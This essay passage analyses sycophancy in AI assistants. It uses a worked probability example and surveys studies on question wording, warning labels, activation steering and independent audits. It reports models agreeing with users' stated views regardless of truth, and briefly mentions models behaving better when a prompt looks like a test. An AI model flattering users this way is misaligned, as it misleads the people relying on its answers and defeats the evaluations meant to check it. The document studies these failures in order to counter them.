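To rely correctly on an assistant's agreement, a user has to know how strongly that agreement supports the claim. Suppose Otto is 60 per cent confident that the museum stays open late on Fridays, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. He asks neutrally, and the assistant says yes. If it says yes to such questions 85 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false, Otto should multiply his odds by 85/20, or 4.25. That raises them to about 6.4 to 1, so he should now be about 86 per cent confident.

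Now suppose he has let the assistant see that he leans towards yes. The assistant then says yes 95 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 80 per cent if it is false. A yes now multiplies his odds by only 95/80, or about 1.19, and should raise his confidence to 64 per cent. If he treats it like the answer to a neutral question, he will be 22 percentage points too confident.

The table also shows what he should conclude from a "no", and what happens if he seems to lean towards no and the assistant defers to him just as much in that direction.

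| How Otto asks | Yes if true | Yes if false | His confidence after a yes | His confidence after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrally | 85% | 20% | 86% | 22% |
| Leaning towards yes | 95% | 80% | 64% | 27% |
| Leaning towards no | 20% | 5% | 86% | 56% |

When the assistant contradicts his apparent view, its answer is about as good evidence as an answer to a neutral question. If he pretends to doubt that the museum opens late and the assistant still says it does, he can be 86 per cent confident that it does. But in most conversations the assistant will agree with the view he pretends to hold, and he will learn little.

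Otto might instead estimate how much to trust the assistant as a whole. If he asks neutrally half the time and shows a leaning towards yes the other half, it answers yes to 90 per cent of true claims and 50 per cent of false ones overall. A yes should then raise his confidence in a claim from 60 to 73 per cent. That is too low whenever he has asked neutrally and too high whenever he has shown a leaning. He has to judge how much to trust the assistant separately for each kind of question and each way of asking it.

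The numbers in the example are invented, but a large test supports the general pattern. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions between two reasonable options, such as two names for a cat. When the user claimed to have settled on an option before asking whether it was better, the models agreed 24 percentage points more often on average than when the user just asked, compared with 30 points in Otto's example. Agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models. But Parikh's questions have no right answers, so we can't use the results to estimate how much evidence a model's yes still provides.

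People could at least learn to allow for sycophancy. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which follow a pattern. If an AI's errors were all random, the best policy would be to follow whichever was more accurate on average, the AI or the person. Sycophantic errors are systematic, and the user is unusually well placed to see the pattern because it depends partly on what they typed.

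### Asking without a hint

The easiest remedy is to ask a question instead of stating an opinion. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested this in *Ask Don't Tell* (2026). They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable subjects, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and turned each into matching statements. Some were plain assertions, others began "I believe" or "I am convinced", and others attributed the view to "the user". They gave all the questions and statements to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

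Models showed almost no sycophancy when users asked questions. Sycophancy was 24 percentage points higher on the researchers' scale when users made statements, and it rose with the certainty they expressed. Having a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. This worked best when one model rewrote the statement and a second model answered, seeing only the question. Rewriting "I believe" as "the user believes" helped only slightly, and less than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

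Two of the tested models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also scored all the replies for faults such as excessive agreement and alignment with the user's preferences. A neutral question gives an assistant no stated view to agree with, so some of the improvement comes from how the researchers defined the fault. They also chose questions without clear answers, so we don't know whether the rewritten questions got more accurate replies. Still, rewriting the question seems more dependable than telling models not to be sycophantic, which in *SWAY* (2026) left the problem largely unchanged and made some models worse.

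Some users have learned on their own to ask neutral questions. One person quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) thinks that even "Is Banana an allergen?" hints too much at the expected answer, and asks instead about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas.

Parikh's results support this caution. The models he tested answered yes 48 per cent of the time when he asked whether an option was the better choice, but 71 per cent when he asked whether to go with it. He asked about both options in every pair, so a model that answered yes to exactly one option in each pair would average 50 per cent. A rate of 71 per cent means the models must often have answered yes to whichever option the user mentioned. Neither question expresses a preference, but a yes to the second is much weaker evidence that the option is better.

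He also found that leading questions don't always draw more agreement. When the user ended with "right?", most older models agreed at least as often as they did when asked neutrally which option was better, while many newer ones agreed less often. In a smaller test, "isn't it?" had a similar effect. So a recent assistant may be less likely to agree when Otto says "It's on 51st Street, isn't it?" than when he asks neutrally. But these newer models agreed more when the user said "maybe?" or claimed to have already decided. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less with "right?" than with the neutral question, but 48 points more when the user claimed to have decided, so it seems to be reacting against the wording rather than the user's preference.

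This makes it hard for a user to correct for sycophancy after the fact. Otto would need to know how his particular assistant responds to each way of revealing a view, and those responses change between releases, so it is easier for him not to reveal his view.

### Asking for the other side

Otto could also ask the assistant for the best case against his view. Groups have long appointed a devil's advocate to challenge the prevailing opinion. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people in this role often argue weakly for points they don't believe, and their colleagues may come to dislike them. A language model can take the role without that social risk. The paper cites an experiment by Chiang and others in which a model playing devil's advocate improved a group's predictions of risk under certain conditions.

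An assistant will produce an opposing case on request whether Otto is right or wrong, so the existence of one is not itself evidence. He has to judge for himself how good the arguments are. Asking for the opposing case does help counter selective evidence, because an assistant that had shown him only good meals at the restaurant would now have to show him some bad ones.

Kudina, Ballsun-Stanton and Alfano (2025), in *The use of large language models as scaffolds for proleptic reasoning*, recommend that students use these models to practise proleptic reasoning, which means anticipating objections to an argument and answering them in advance. They compare ChatGPT to a drunk tutor who always sounds authoritative and is usually correct, but whose claims a student must always question. ChatGPT's errors do little harm here, because a student can learn from working out why an objection fails. They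 borrow an image from Plato's *Meno*, in which true opinions run away unless a person ties them down by working out the reason for them.

The method works best for people who already know a good deal about the subject, as Kudina and colleagues stress. A beginner may not be able to tell a bad objection from a good one. A student may also conclude that an argument has survived a serious test when a sycophantic assistant has offered only weak objections, a danger Kudina and colleagues don't discuss. Their evidence comes largely from teaching experience, including reports from students who got better work out of these tools by spending more time on their assignments.

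### Looking at the evidence itself

Outside evidence is useful to Otto because his wording can't influence it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less, while people who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on it more. This is a correlation, so people who already distrusted the AI may have gone to the evidence. But it fits the results showing that explanations tend to increase agreement without improving judgment. The AI produces both the answer and the explanation, so if it is following the user's opinion, the explanation can follow that opinion too.

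A user can confirm a fact such as a museum's opening hours by checking the museum's website. The nearest equivalent for a quarrel is to ask the other person or a friend who saw what happened. Checking a citation that the assistant chose is less useful, because the citation may be genuine and still one-sided.

### Warnings

Companies could warn users that assistants flatter. Simulated users who were warned did far better than those who were not, but experiments on real people have found nearly the opposite.

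Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw one that also warned that this can harm relationships. Both warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made them less inclined to use it again. Neither reliably changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A label saying only that the chatbot was an AI had no measurable effect. The experiment could have missed a small benefit from the labels, but its results make a large one very unlikely.

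Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a short warning cut the change in people's political views by about 48 per cent. In their two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a model instructed to change their minds. The warning was that models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may emphasise one side of an issue. Telling people which way the model would argue added no clear benefit. The warning did not significantly lower their general trust in generative AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also found that disclosing an intent to persuade reduced persuasion, although about a fifth of the people who saw the disclosure could not correctly recall it.

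The warning about the sycophantic chatbot lowered people's trust in it but not its influence, while the warning in the political experiments did the reverse. The most likely explanation is that the models took different sides. In the political experiments, the model nearly always argued against the person's first opinion, so the warning gave people a reason to reject arguments they were already inclined to reject. The sycophantic chatbot took people's side, so they had to use the warning against a conclusion they liked. The subject matter alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study by Marvel and Ju in which warnings failed to stop sycophancy from making people overconfident in political discussions.

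A general warning also gives users too little information to correct for sycophancy. The simulated users knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chose its replies and applied this to each one. A banner saying that a chatbot "may agree" isn't enough for Otto to work out that a particular yes should leave him 64 per cent confident rather than 86. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may also accept that flattery works on others while doubting that it works on themselves.

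### Changing the assistant

Developers can try to change the assistant rather than its users. One approach targets the model's assumptions about the user. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe what a user probably wanted. For requests for personal advice, the most common two-word phrase in the answers was "seeking validation". The researchers then found patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to such assumptions. Altering those patterns reduced sycophancy, which is evidence that the assumptions help cause it.

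Cheng and colleagues also found that people expect more objective answers from an AI than from another person, even when they ask both the same question. A model trained on human conversation may therefore offer comfort to someone who wants information. If an assistant stated its assumption before answering, Otto could correct it, and he would learn when he had revealed a view without meaning to. Cheng and colleagues have not shown that users would benefit in this way, and altering a model's internal activity is a job for developers.

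As described earlier, instructing models not to defer to the user also makes them less willing to accept good corrections. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that the two effects were closely correlated (0.87 for the four leading commercial models). In open models, removing a tiny set of internal weights that supported sycophancy left other abilities largely intact but weakened the models' response to corrections from reliable sources, so sycophancy and accepting good corrections seem to share some mechanisms.

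These experiments did not retrain any model, and training that rewards a model for weighing each claim by its support might avoid the trade-off. But training can also fail to produce the intended behavior. None of the four openly documented training processes that Parikh examined produced the newer commercial models' resistance to "right?", so that resistance may come from some extra step. If developers had trained their models on requests of roughly that form, the models would pass any test that used it but still give way to a user who sounded unsure.

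For Otto, a good fix would reduce the 80 per cent rate at which the assistant confirms false claims he leans towards, without reducing the 95 per cent rate for true ones. A model that merely disagreed more often would confirm fewer claims of both kinds.

### Assistants that ask questions

Other proposals would have the assistant give fewer answers. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, argues that people who refuse AI help may be unable to cope with the number of choices modern life demands, but people who accept it may let the system's framing determine their choices. He compares this to "nudging", as when an employer enrols its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Staff can still choose either way, but the default influences what they choose. An AI that framed most of a person's decisions would have far more influence than a default of this kind.

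Koralus instead proposes an assistant modelled on Socrates, which would ask questions that help people examine their own views. He wants truth-seeking to remain decentralised, with many people reaching their own judgments and learning from the results, rather than a single system guiding everyone towards the answer it has chosen.

Some indirect evidence supports this. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that talking to an AI corrected people's false beliefs but didn't make them better at judging new claims on their own. It cites other research in which people went along with systems that confidently "tell" rather than "ask", and did less critical thinking as a result. That doesn't establish that an assistant that asks questions would do better, because its questions could also follow the user's opinion. For example, asking Otto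 what his friend did to upset him could reinforce his side of the story, while asking what his friend would say about it could lead him to consider the friend's side.

A Socratic assistant would also be a nuisance for many purposes. Someone who asks when a museum closes doesn't need to be asked why they want to know. The proposal makes most sense for decisions and personal disputes, where users know things the assistant doesn't and the assistant's verdict is least reliable.

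### Who does the checking

Most of these remedies leave the work to the user, who could in principle check every answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes "cognitive forcing functions", program features that prompt people to think analytically about an AI's suggestion. They reduced overreliance, but often made the program less usable and satisfying. People who have to think hard about every reply may well switch to an assistant that doesn't require it. Checking every answer also conflicts most directly with cognitive extension. Under Clark's original conditions, an assistant that Otto checks every time is not part of his mind, though Andrada would allow that it could be.

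The second possibility is that users learn good habits. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark argues that recognising our hybrid nature should change how we think about the threats and promises of AI. According to *Doom Researching*, his "extended cognitive hygiene" is meant to ensure that delegated thinking contributes to a person's own thinking rather than degrading it. People should be as discerning about what they let AI do for them as about what they allow into their biological minds. *Doom Researching* applies the idea to what people delegate. A researcher can have an AI find a reference and still use her own judgment, but she gives that judgment up if she has the AI decide which questions matter.

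Hygiene of this kind can be compatible with the endorsement condition, which rules out scrutiny of the answers Otto gets but not care in how he asks for them. Suppose Otto has learned to ask the assistant questions without first giving his own view, and does this without thinking, as a driver checks the mirror. If he then accepts what the assistant tells him, he still meets the condition. Inga might do something similar with her own memory by making a habit of recalling an event before she listens to anyone else's account of it.

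Such a habit is compatible with cognitive extension, but it isn't enough. An assistant that stores a profile of Otto may know his view even if he doesn't state it. A new model may respond differently to wording that worked well with the old one, and he may get no feedback showing this. He is also most likely to forget the habit when he is upset and wants agreement. Software could do part of the job for him. In the two-model method that Dubois and colleagues tested, one model removes the user's opinion before the other answers, so Otto wouldn't have to leave it out himself.

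Third, outside auditors could do the checking. Patients can trust replacement lenses for cataracts from the first day because other people have tested them. Auditors could ask each new version of an assistant thousands of questions in neutral and leading forms and publish how often it confirms true and false claims of each kind. Otto needed these figures to work out how much evidence a yes gave him, and no individual user could collect them. Parikh's test costs about a dollar per model, so auditors could probably afford to repeat at least simple tests at every release.

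An independent audit could also let Otto meet the condition that Carter and Kallestrup added, that a person must endorse a resource's reliability without circular reasoning. He would still need some reason to trust the auditor, but finding one is much easier than judging every answer. Most people come to trust a bathroom scale or a medicine in the same way.

The audit would need new wording for each release, as Parikh recommends, because developers may train their models to pass a test that never changes. Auditors would need to test the website that people use, since Klem and Peters found that three of four assistants were more sycophantic there. They would also have to allow for models that behave better when a prompt looks like a test. Reporting only an average over all questions would repeat the mistake of trusting or distrusting the assistant as a whole.

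Auditors also can't observe how a particular person uses an assistant. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that users can often give better evidence than institutions about whether their use is cognitive extension, helpful scaffolding or harmful dependency. Otto knows whether he has stopped checking and whether he tends to state his opinion first. But his account has limits too, because people in the experiments often failed to notice sycophancy, and it could sway them even when they trusted the assistant less.

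*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls automatic endorsement the main way teams of people and AI fail. That is a good reason not to accept everything an assistant produces, but a weaker objection to accepting the kinds of answers that auditors have found reliable, when the questions are asked in the way they tested. If Otto accepts only those answers, his reliance is calibrated even though he doesn't think about it, and the assistant could be part of his mind for those questions. His reliance would stop being safe if the company changed the model and nobody repeated the audit.

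When people disagree about who was at fault in one of Otto's quarrels, auditors can't score the assistant's verdicts for accuracy, but they can test whether the verdicts change depending on who tells the story. If they do, Otto shouldn't accept them automatically, even if he thinks he has told his side neutrally.
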